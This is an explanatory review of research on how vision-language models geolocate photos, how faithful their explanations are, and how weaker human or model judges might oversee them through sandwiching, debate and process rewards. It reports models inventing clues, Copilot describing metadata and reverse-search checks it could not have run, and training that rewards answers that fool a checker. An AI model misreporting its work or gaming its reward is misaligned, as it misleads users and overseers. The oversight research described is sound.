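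Zhou and colleagues used the two measures to select 3,000 photos in which a landmark strongly misled Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Because the photos were chosen for this effect, they can't be used to estimate how common landmark bias is. They then trained a much smaller Qwen model to examine several regions of a photo before answering, which raised its share of guesses within 25 km on these photos from 16.8% to 27.3%. GPT-4o reached 30.5% without this training.

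Part of the training rewarded explanations that another model judged accurate, coherent and based on more than one clue. On the 237 Im2GPS photos, this reward added only three correct answers at the city level. Training a model to cite a wider range of clues may make its explanations look more thorough without making it use those clues. Zhou and colleagues' heat maps show attention spread more evenly after training, but such maps have the weaknesses already described for PIGEON's.

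### Asking models what they would have answered

Asking a model whether it would have given the same answer without a clue would take much less work than editing the photo. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well ten vision-language models could answer such questions. The questions were about whole inputs instead of single clues, and the tasks did not include geolocation. In one task, the models assigned genres to films from a plot summary, a poster or both. Others used mathematical problems shown as text and as a picture, and driving scenes divided between two sets of cameras.

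When the models had both the summary and the poster, they predicted what they would have answered from each one alone. For 48.8% of films, their predictions implied that the summary alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. When the researchers supplied the inputs separately, this was true of only 25.5%. For 38% of films, neither input alone reproduced the answer, but the predictions implied this for only 14.3%.

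The models did no better at predicting the effect of an input they had not yet seen. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. On the film task, supplying the missing input changed a median of 70.1% of answers. The median predicted rate was below 10% on every task.

Some of this gap comes from the method. A single added genre counted as a changed answer, and the prompt told models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. In a further test of two models, removing that reminder raised the median predicted rate of changed answers for films from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across four alternative wordings of the prompt, answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 cases. Javadov and colleagues also found that answers changed when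 the second input repeated the information in the first, so some changes come from a model's inconsistency rather than from new evidence.

The results fit Goedecke's finding that o3's guesses didn't improve with a prompt built from its explanations of its own mistakes. A model's claim that it would have answered Malaysia without the sign also needs checking, which a researcher can do by erasing the sign.

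### What a faithfulness test for geolocation would need

A proper test would begin with the clues in the model's own explanation. Ding and colleagues did this for questions about everyday objects, driving and spatial relations. They extracted up to two clues from each explanation, edited those clues in the picture, and asked the question again. A model passed only if both its new answer and its new explanation fitted the edited picture. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 60% of the time. One model that failed had identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings.

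The researchers would have to choose the edits before seeing their effects and report all of them, unlike GeoCloak, which keeps the most effective of three. They should also predict each edit's effect. If poles support Malaysia over Indonesia, replacing them with Indonesian poles should move the guess towards Indonesia, not merely away from Malaysia. An expert would have to approve the new poles, since an image generator may draw a type that exists in neither country. GeoCloak's volunteers judged whether a picture looked natural, but were told to ignore whether it was geographically correct.

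Checks that the rest of the picture is unchanged would need to be strict. Ding and colleagues accepted an edit if it changed more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and less than 30% of those outside it. That may be adequate for a question about a racket, but in a street scene, an edit could erase the faint dashes that distinguish Norway from Sweden and still be accepted.

A model's answer can change even when the editor has been told to leave the picture unchanged. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a control in which the editor reproduced 500 pictures without removing anything. One model, answering before it explained, changed its answer on 3.6% of these pictures and on 9.4% of those from which the editor had removed an object. Reproducing a picture therefore changed the answer more than a third as often as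 removing an object did. A test would need roughly 280 pictures in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It should also include edits to objects that the explanation doesn't mention but that are similar in size to those it does.

The same study shows why researchers should measure more than changed answers. Its simplest score counted a failure only when the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the removed object. Answers seldom changed, so the eight models' high scores, between 86% and 96%, are weak evidence that their explanations mentioned the objects that mattered. The study therefore also measured how far the probabilities shifted and whether larger shifts went with mentions of the object. On one set of questions, the average correlation was 0.30 when the model explained its answer afterwards and 0.20 when it reasoned first. On the other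 set, the figures were 0.26 and 0.13. Explanations were only somewhat more likely to mention objects that mattered, and reasoning before answering did not strengthen the link. For a model that returns no probabilities, a researcher could estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

The test would have to change clues in groups as well as one at a time, because several clues may support the same place. Five clues can be changed in 31 different combinations, counting each clue alone, so fully testing even one photo takes dozens of edits. If the answer stays the same after every clue in the explanation has been replaced, something else in the photo is producing it. The model may have used a clue it didn't mention, or it may have recognised the place from its training data. The usual controls, such as using new photos and turning off web search, would help to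 distinguish these possibilities.

The test would not work on invented clues like those the GeoRC champions found, since an editor can't remove a pole that isn't in the photo. A pass also would not prove that an explanation was faithful. Ding and colleagues take a pass to mean only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency. Editing also creates scenes that don't exist, such as a Malaysian road with Indonesian poles, and a model may weigh a clue differently when it contradicts the rest of the photo.

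## GeoContext and the Tow Center test: can models and people check a claimed location?

Much work with photos starts with a claimed location. A photo of a flooded street is captioned as Valencia, or a delivery driver sends a picture of a doorway as proof of arrival, and somebody has to accept or reject the claim. This seems easier than finding the location from scratch, because the answer is only yes or no. An analyst with good reference images can often check the claim by matching fixed features. In September 2026, Zhang and Wang tested whether vision-language models can check it from just the photo and the place name.

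The idea came from a trip on which one of the two researchers photographed a building and asked a model what it was. The model named a more famous building a few hundred metres away.

Zhang and Wang's benchmark, GeoContext, covers 109 sites in 30 cities, with street-level photos from the volunteer collection Mapillary. For each site, it lists reference points up to 6 km away, such as parks, stations and museums. They tested five models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a large and a small version of the open-weight Qwen3-VL. In one task, the user gives the model a rough hint and asks where the photo was taken. In the other, the model judges a claim about the photo's location.

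### A true but rough hint

The hint is a true sentence such as "I took this photo near [reference point]", but the reference point may be 0.5 to 6 km away. The model must name a neighbourhood and a building, and may not answer "unknown". Zhang and Wang also asked about each photo without a hint.

The researchers then divided the sites by how well the models had done without help. They call the images legible at the 44 sites where at least half of the unaided answers were within 1 km of the true location, and illegible at the other 65. An "illegible" photo may be perfectly sharp, because the label reflects only whether the models could place it. The division is rough because it rests on a median of only five answers per site.

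The table compares the error in the model's answer with the hint's distance from the true location. A ratio of 1 means the answer was as far from the true location as the hint was.

| Distance to the hint | Median ratio, illegible images | Median ratio, legible images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Zhang and Wang conclude that when the image is illegible, "the answer is the hint". This is a bit too strong, because the models repeated the hint in only 29.6% of their answers about illegible images, compared with 18.6% for legible ones. That is enough to produce a median of exactly 1.00 if the remaining answers split about evenly between better and worse than the hint. The rate for illegible images also varied a lot between models. It was 51.1% for the small Qwen model and 15.7% for Gemini.

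Repeating a true hint is sensible when the photo gives no better information. At the illegible sites, a hint from the nearest band raised the share of answers within 1 km by 9 to 20 percentage points for four of the five models. Hints most clearly harmed Gemini at the legible sites, where it did about 8 points worse with a nearby hint than without one. But the hints in this experiment were always true. An investigator who mentions a suspected place and gets it back could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation, so it would be safer to ask first without naming the place.

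Zhang and Wang tried two remedies. First, they warned the models that the user might be wrong and told them to rely mainly on what they could see. The models then repeated the hint less often. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.2% at the legible sites but hardly changed at the illegible ones (22.6% to 23.0%), where the models had little evidence besides the hint. Second, they gave three of the models a checklist based on the kinds of clue that GeoRC's champions cite. These models had to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain before answering. They filled in the checklist almost every time, but their accuracy was the same on illegible images and one point higher on legible ones, a difference that chance could explain. Completing the checklist was therefore not evidence of a more reliable answer.

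### Accepting or rejecting a claim

In the second task, the model sees a photo and has to decide whether the camera was within 150 metres of a named place. Delivery and ride-hailing companies treat a driver as having arrived at roughly that distance. The model answers yes or no and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. It gets no map, coordinates or city. False claims name a place between 150 metres and 6 km from the camera. This part of the benchmark used 100 photos from 90 of the sites and produced 6,270 answers.

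A hit is a true claim that the model accepts, and a false acceptance is a false claim that it accepts. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that says yes to everything has a perfect hit rate. Zhang and Wang therefore combined the two in a measure called d-prime (written d′), which psychologists use to separate how well a judge can tell two cases apart from how readily the judge says yes:

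d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false acceptance rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If a model accepts claims more readily, H and F both rise, but d′ should stay about the same. A d′ of 0 means the model accepts true and false claims equally often. With a d′ of 1, a judge with no bias toward yes or no accepts 69% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones.

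If a company received 1,000 claims, of which only 100 were true, and checked them with either Gemini 3.6 Flash or Claude Opus 5, the models' overall rates in the experiment would give these results.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 93.5% | 47.2% |
| False acceptance rate, F | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Right answers on the 100 true claims | 94 | 47 |
| Right answers on the 900 false claims | 584 | 782 |
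| Accuracy | 67.8% | 82.9% |
| d′ | 1.51 + 0.38 = 1.90 | −0.07 + 1.12 = 1.05 |

Opus 5 has much higher accuracy than Gemini, but only because it tends to answer "no" and most of the claims are false. A program that rejected every claim without looking at the photo would have even higher accuracy, at 90%. If half of the claims were true, Gemini's accuracy would be 79% and Opus's would be 67%. Opus is more accurate only when fewer than about a third of the claims are true.

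The company might still prefer Opus if each false claim it accepts costs the company a lot of money. But Gemini would be the better starting point if its makers or users could make it stricter. If the bell-curve assumption behind d′ holds, a version of Gemini that accepted only 13.1% of the false claims would accept about 78% of the true ones, compared with Opus's 47%.

The next table gives d′ according to how far the false place was from the camera.

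| Distance to the false place | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-VL, small | Qwen3-VL, large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150–300 m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 300–700 m | 1.61 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.7–1.5 km | 2.16 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1.5–3 km | 2.34 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 3–6 km | 2.36 | 1.95 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.82 |

No model reached a d′ of 1 in the nearest band, the one that matters for telling the right street from the next. Even with Gemini's d′ of 0.68, an unbiased judge would be right only 63% of the time if half the claims were true.

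The nearest band is a harsh test, though. A claimed place 140 metres from the camera counts as true and one 160 metres away as false, and a photo seldom contains anything that distinguishes the two. People might also do badly, but Zhang and Wang didn't test any. The weaker models' errors are harder to excuse in the farthest band, where the false place is in another part of the city and Haiku still scored below 1.

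To confirm that the models were using the photo, Zhang and Wang kept the claims and swapped in photos from another continent. The models accepted 5.0% of these claims, compared with 37.7% of the ordinary false claims. Haiku was the exception, accepting 18.1%, close to the 20% at which the researchers had decided in advance to call the whole task invalid. When shown a plain grey picture instead, no model accepted any claim.

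They had also decided to call the benchmark informative only if d′ was below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the farthest. The pooled figures for all five models were 0.33 and 1.20, so they reported the result as inconclusive. The differences between the models are clearer than any conclusion about models in general.

### Confidence is a poor filter

If a company sent only answers with a stated confidence below 0.8 to a person, it would miss 83.8% of the false acceptances, including all 177 from the small Qwen model. Across the five models, the median confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones, which suggests that confidence carries some information. However, for Gemini and both Qwen models, the median for false acceptances was also 0.95.

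By contrast, only 9.8% of Opus 5's false acceptances had a confidence of 0.8 or more, and Zhang and Wang consider it the one model whose confidence a company could use to filter mistakes. Such filtering also requires Opus to be more confident when it accepts a true claim, but the paper reports the confidence of correct acceptances only for all five models combined.

### Adding a map or a satellite image

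An analyst would use more than a place's name to judge a claimed location. In *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) gave models some of the material an analyst would use. Their dataset comes from the work of 22 fact-checking organisations, and a small part of it concerns claimed locations. The model sees a real photo from a fact-check and a candidate place, shown as a name, a map, a satellite image, or a map and satellite image together. The wrong candidates are plausible because GPT-4o had suggested them as likely locations.

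In one case, the photo shows a canal bridge over a network of roads. The satellite image of the Sart Canal Bridge in Belgium shows the same network. The other candidate, the Ringvaart aqueduct, crosses a four-lane motorway that isn't in the photo, so a person can rule it out with one look at each picture.

The models mostly did worse with the overhead views than with the place name. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the five, scored 80.8 with the name, 74.4 with the map, 67.5 with the satellite image and 65.6 with both views, on a scale where random guessing gets about 49. Geng and colleagues think that many models recognise a place from its name but have trouble matching a street-level photo to a view from above. If so, they are weak at the step that lets an analyst confirm an unfamiliar place. But the test had only 72 cases, and every overhead view used the same zoom level, which suited some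 places badly. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so later ones may do better.

Some evidence lets a person check a claimed location without knowing what the place looks like. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 system that worked out the sun's position from a single shadow and compared it with the position expected at the claimed time and place. It flagged 91.5% of the falsified photos. It could expose a photo with the wrong country or hour, but it couldn't distinguish two neighbouring streets, because the sun's position is almost the same in both.

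### The Tow Center's news photos

Journalists usually need to check more than the place. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, gave seven chatbots ten photos by photojournalists from well-known news organisations. It asked them whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. CJR reports that only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, had the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

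That standard is much stricter than naming the place. The models identified the location more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. Road signs and vegetation don't reveal a photographer's name, so a model has to find the published picture. A fact-checker could do that fairly quickly with reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for the description. This led o4-mini-high to confuse a kitchen in Morocco, damaged in the 2023 earthquake, with one in Kharkiv damaged by Russian shelling, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

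One of the ten photos showed people walking through the flooded streets of Valencia on 30 October 2024. Perplexity listed the format of a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water as clues, and found the right place, date and photographer. It was the only one of the ten photos that Perplexity Pro got fully right. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Since the other clues pointed to Europe, it answered that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy.

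The words really were on the shirt, but the mistake was treating a slogan on clothing as evidence of the wearer's location. The shirt is an everyday version of the false signs in SIGNPOST-BENCH. In this case a layperson could have caught the error, because most people know that a tourist shirt can be worn anywhere.

Copilot's answer about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar was harder to fault from the text alone because it described a series of checks, much like the imaginary searches in some GeoRC explanations. Copilot claimed to have extracted the metadata, run the picture through three reverse image search services, used Bellingcat's shadow analysis tool and looked up US copyright records. It concluded that a John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. The file was a screenshot with no such details in its metadata, so at least that check could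 not have produced the answer. A reader who compared the picture with the cathedral would have seen the mistake at once, but the list of methods makes that comparison seem unnecessary.

The chatbots also made errors about whether the photos were real. All ten were authentic, but every system labeled at least one AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so six times. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo from Gaza after reporting that a thorough reverse search had not found it in reputable outlets, which it said would have published such a striking scene. That inference would be reasonable if the search had been thorough, but the photo had been widely published. A chatbot's failed search is poor evidence that a picture doesn't exist elsewhere. Some verdicts also changed when the testers uploaded a screenshot instead of the downloaded file.

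Ten photos are a small sample, and these chatbots are now more than a year old. GPT-5 was already better than o4-mini-high, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. Better search tools should help most with finding the photographer and the date.

### Do people and models do better together?

None of the studies discussed here measures a person, a real model and the two together on the same pictures, so none shows whether the combination geolocates photos better than either one alone. It is reasonable to expect that it would, because a person might catch the Venice Beach error and a model might recognise a number plate that the person doesn't know.

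The closest experiment is in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024). They asked 252 people which city photos showed: New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers fixed the adviser's answers in advance so that 70% were right, and varied only the confidence it displayed. People without help were right 65.1% of the time on these photos.

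Half of the participants practised without feedback. The other half learned after each practice photo whether they had been right, and the researchers told them whether the adviser was overconfident, underconfident or neither. The table shows how many percentage points people gained by seeing the advice.

| Adviser's average confidence | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
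| 70% (correct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

If each group started near the 65.1% average, the people whose adviser had the correct confidence would have finished at about 77%, better than they did alone and better than the adviser's 70%. The other groups would have finished at 72% to 73%, too close to 70% to be sure they beat the adviser.

This is good evidence that people can sometimes tell which advice to take. But the result depends on which photos the adviser got wrong, and the researchers chose those photos. If the adviser's errors were unrelated to people's, both would be wrong on about 10% of the photos (0.349 × 0.30), and someone who always knew whether to trust the adviser or themselves could be right on almost 90%. A real model may fail on the same featureless scenes that people get wrong, so its advice would help much less. Choosing among three famous cities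 is also far easier than finding an unknown road.

The effect of false confidence is probably more general. Without feedback, only about a quarter of the participants noticed that an adviser's confidence was too high or too low, and people with the overconfident adviser switched to its wrong answers more often. After feedback, about three quarters recognised the problem, but they then trusted the adviser's answers less, including the right ones, and gained hardly anything overall. Warning people that a model is overconfident may therefore lead them to reject right answers instead of accepting wrong ones. Judging by GeoContext's confidence figures, some real models would probably put their users in this position.

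Outside geolocation, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) found that people who saw an image classifier's label and confidence did about four points better than the classifier alone at judging ordinary pictures. This comparison, too, leaves out one of the three conditions, people working without the classifier.

An earlier study of geolocation found a language model less useful than a search engine. Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, had 60 people play six two-minute rounds of a game like GeoGuessr. Half could use Microsoft's Bing search engine and the other half Bing Chat, the chatbot based on it. After the researchers excluded five people who never used their tool, the search group averaged 3,189 points out of 5,000 and the chatbot group 2,725.

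The chatbot couldn't take images, so participants had to describe the pictures or type in words from signs. Over half of those using the chatbot found it hard to phrase a useful question. Chatbot users averaged about one query per round, compared with two for the search group. For the company name "Camuzzi gas del sur", the chatbot correctly explained that it was a gas distributor in Argentina, while the search engine showed a map of Ushuaia, which was the answer. Because the chatbot couldn't read a photo or easily produce a map, the study shows little about people working with current models. It also had no group working without help and no test of a model alone.

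Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster, has built a tool for the problem those participants had. *SPOT* (Khellaf, Schlicht and colleagues, 2025) explains how a language model turns a journalist's typed description of a scene into a search of OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. For example, a journalist might ask for a church near both a petrol station and a railway line. The tool finds matching places, and the journalist compares them with the photo.

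The opposite division of labour, in which the machine looks at the photo and proposes places, would suit the volunteers of PhotoMappers. Since 2017 they have found pictures of American disasters on social media and worked out their locations, so that emergency services know what has happened on the ground. After Hurricane Ian in 2022 they located 457 pictures in three days. In *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) used 12,663 of the project's photos to test whether AI could take over part of this work.

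Their system compared each disaster photo with street-level and satellite images of candidate places and ranked the places by similarity. On 2,347 test photos, it ranked the right place first 40.9% of the time and in the top ten 69.5% of the time. The last stage of the ranking raised the first-place rate from 36.2% to 40.9%, but it relied on each place in the test having exactly one matching photo, which a rescue service with a single new photo could not rely on.

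The researchers treated the volunteers' locations, which the project's staff had checked, as the correct answers. This is reasonable, but the study can't show that the system is more accurate than the volunteers, because every disagreement between them counted as the system's error.

A second part of the study examined how well models explain why a photo matches a place. The models were better at describing the general layout of roads, buildings and open space than at using signs, landmarks and other details specific to one place. The researchers conclude that volunteers remain hard to replace for such details, especially where a storm has damaged them. That may well be true, but the study had no volunteers do the same task for comparison. The standard for a correct explanation came from a larger model, Qwen-3.8-Max. Two experts reviewed its judgments for a tenth of the samples.

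Li and colleagues propose that AI should draw up a shortlist and people should make the final choice. Nobody has yet tested this on the PhotoMappers pictures. If a volunteer always recognised the right place when it was on a list of ten, the volunteer and the system together would locate about 69% of the photos, far more than the system does alone. For the other 31%, the volunteer would have to reject all ten places because none would be right. A volunteer who accepted only 5% of wrong candidates would still accept at least one from such a list about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the errors were independent. Errors could be more frequent in practice, because the system chooses places that resemble the photo.

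## Photo location as a test of how weaker judges can supervise stronger models

A volunteer who picks one place from a machine's shortlist is supervising a system that may recognize the terrain better than the volunteer can. Researchers in scalable oversight look for procedures that help people in this position. To compare procedures, they need tasks that are too hard for the supervisor but where someone can still find out who was right.

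In photo geolocation, the experimenter knows the photo's coordinates and can hide them from the judge. Error is measured in kilometres, so the score shows partial improvements, such as cutting a miss from 5,000 km to 50 km, that right-or-wrong scoring would not. The experimenter can also choose the skill gap between judge and model, since both people and models range from weak to champion level.

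### The sandwiching design

The usual design for such experiments comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get results from the model that match the more capable group's judgment. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's rule that no data from the more capable group should enter the training process, since a model could otherwise succeed by copying that group.

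*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts grade the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the result once a model is better than every expert.

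In their own, simpler trial, participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from two benchmarks, MMLU, which uses specialised exams, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
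| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, although the model was often wrong. But each task had only four participants. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth participant from each group for scoring 84% and 89% without help, because that was better than the model and the test required participants who were weaker than it. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which the supervisor of a superhuman model would not have. The participants were also overconfident: when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

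One of the participants' tactics would carry over easily to photographs. They asked the model for separate facts before asking for its answer, so that a wrong answer couldn't sway them early. Someone checking a location could likewise ask what the electricity poles look like before asking for the country.

### How it would run with GeoGuessr scenes

Nobody appears to have published a sandwiching, debate or critique experiment that uses photo geolocation. It would not be hard to set one up.

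The non-experts would be people who seldom play GeoGuessr. They would first locate some scenes without help, and the researchers would exclude anyone who outscored the model, using a cutoff chosen beforehand. As usual, web search would be off and the scenes would contain no place names. New photographs would be safer than Street View scenes, but the champions know Street View best.

Each participant would then see a photo. Depending on their group, they would see it alone, with the model's proposed place, with the place and an explanation, or with a chat window for questioning the model. Participants would accept or reject the place, state their confidence and drop their own pin. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar setup for checking facts in text, in which an AI's fact-check appeared in a box with a warning that it could be misleading. At the end, the places would be checked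 against the photo's coordinates, and the champions would grade the explanations by checking whether each clue was in the photo and pointed to the place named.

Another group should see explanations by a text model that is given the proposed place but not the photo, like the ones Talreja and colleagues used as a baseline. If participants judged the places no better with the real explanations than with these, the real ones would add nothing a judge could use.

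The test also needs enough wrong answers to measure how often participants accept them. If the model names the right country 90% of the time, 200 scenes contain only 20 wrong answers. If participants accepted half of those 20, the estimated acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 200 wrong answers, the margin would fall to about 7 points. Researchers would have to include far more wrong answers than the model normally gives and tell participants they had done so, because people otherwise rely on what they have heard about a model's record.

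### Debates and critiques about images

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. An ordinary chatbot that names a photo's location and defends its answer is close to a consultant.

An example in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* suggests what an opponent could add. Casapu saw a white house with a red hipped roof, which pointed to Spain or Portugal, and trees like those of a eucalyptus forest, which fitted northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. A consultant arguing for Portugal could truthfully describe the roof and the trees without mentioning the signposts.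 An opponent arguing for Galicia would bring them up. The judge would still not know what Portuguese signposts look like, but could look that up instead of having to assess the whole landscape.

The evidence on debate with images is mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, one of which used college-level questions with pictures. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to defend. Consultancy was easy to beat in this setup because half the consultants were arguing for something false. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. On the picture questions, the judge and the debaters all saw the picture. Only one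 of the judge models could take images, and it was the same model as the debaters, so these questions didn't test a weaker judge.

When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, the judge accepted its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones. If the same held for photographs, a single model's explanation would be a poor reason to accept the location it gives.

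In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models that disagreed about an image each described it and argued for their answer over two rounds. A text-only judge model, which could not see the image, then picked the winner. On the disputed questions, the weakest debater had been right 30.7% of the time on its own. The judge was right 46.5% of the time after consulting that model alone and 59.3% after debates that included it. For the strongest debater, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so debate hardly improved on consultancy. An older model trained on the judge's written reasons improved from 45.3% to 52.1% when the reasons came from debates, but got slightly worse when they came from consultancy.

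This judge was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't see the images. It had 32 billion parameters to their 7 billion, so it may well have reasoned better than they did. A layperson judging a location has the opposite problem, since they can see the photo but have little idea what its details mean. Adhikari and Lapata ran debates only where two models disagreed, which would leave out any photo that both models placed in the same wrong country. They also warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description.

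Another experiment prevents debaters from inventing details by making them show parts of the picture instead of describing it. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which builds on a 2018 experiment, the judge has to classify an image after seeing only four of its 36 squares, which the debaters choose. A geolocation debate could use the same rule. A debater that cited a pole would have to show the part of the photo containing it, so the judge would see at once if there was no pole. The rule would not expose a debater that showed a real Czech post and called it German.

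A full debate may be unnecessary. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of code and logic problems, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. It advises researchers to check beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge verifies the criticism. With photographs, a single objection such as "flat signposts are rare in Portugal" might provide most of the benefit of a debate if the critic is usually right about signposts and the judge looks some up.

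### Rewarding the place or the reasons

Supervision also shapes what a model learns. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps that lead to it. Outcome rewards are easy to provide in geolocation because a computer can measure the distance between the guess and the true location. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 90 are right, but 30 of the right answers rest on an invented clue and six of the ten wrong ones contain one. An outcome reward would treat those 30 answers the same as the other 60 right ones.

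| | No invented clue | Invented clue |
|---|---|---|
| Right place | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong place | 4 | 6 |

Checking only the answer passes all 90 right answers, including the 30 with an invented clue, so the model gets the same reward for inventing a pole as for noticing one. A perfect check for invented clues would pass 64 answers. Four of these would be wrong, perhaps because the model saw a real pole but assigned it to the wrong country. Requiring answers to pass both checks would leave the 60 that deserve a reward.

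No such perfect check exists. If a checker caught 70% of the explanations with invented clues and wrongly rejected 10% of the others, requiring both would pass 54 sound answers and nine unsound ones. The share of rewarded answers with an invented clue would fall from a third to a seventh. But these figures describe the model before training, which favours whatever gets past the checker and so could increase the number of unsound answers that pass. A reader of Cotra's post thought such projects were most likely to fail this way, with the model learning to look good to its supervisors without being good.

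Automatic judges of images are not yet reliable enough for us to dismiss the worry. *MJ1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were right only 70% to 76% of the time on a broad test of image judging, and the best open models about 64%. Newer models are probably better. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites evidence that models built to reward good reasoning steps reward fluency instead, so a model trained with them can get near-perfect rewards while its real accuracy stays low.

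One way to test a judge is to change the image, keep the text the same and see whether the verdict changes. An experimenter could erase the poles from a photo of a Malaysian road and resubmit an explanation that cites them. If the judge still approves, it may be ignoring the picture. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* points out that a judge that looked but missed the change would get the same low score on this test. The experimenter should therefore also ask the judge directly whether the photo contains poles, because a judge that doesn't look needs a different remedy from one that can't see small details.

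### GLOBE, a model rewarded for places and visible clues

In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a geolocation model called GLOBE with both kinds of reward. They began with Flickr photos and had two large open-weight models explain where each was taken. They kept a photo only if it seemed possible to locate, the models had found the right place, and their explanations agreed with each other. The objects in the explanations also had to fit those found by a segmentation program, which labels the regions of a picture as road, tree, building and so on. This left 33,000 photos for training and 12,000 for testing.

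They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, on the sum of three weighted rewards. The place reward is 0 for the wrong country, 1 for the right country and city, and something in between for the right country alone. The locatability reward is another model's estimate of how likely it is that anyone could locate the photo. The visual-clue reward is a process reward:

R_vis = (objects in the explanation that have a match) / (all objects in the explanation)

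An object has a match if the segmentation program found something like it in the photo, or if the explanation stored with the photo mentions it.

During training, the model writes several answers to the same photo. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the group has two answers that both name the right city, but all four objects in the first have a match and only two of the four in the second do. With the place reward alone, both answers score 1, so neither is above the average and the model learns nothing about inventing clues. If the visual-clue reward is added with equal weight, the totals are 2.0 and 1.5. The first answer is then 0.25 above the average of 1.75 and the second is 0.25 below it, so training discourages inventing clues.

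| Training | Correct city | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 78.3% |
| Imitating the written explanations | 46.4% | 84.9% |
| Visual-clue reward only | 48.8% | 83.7% |
| Place reward only | 50.3% | 87.3% |
| Place and visual-clue rewards | 50.5% | 87.2% |
| Place and locatability rewards | 51.7% | 87.6% |
| All three (GLOBE) | 53.2% | 88.5% |

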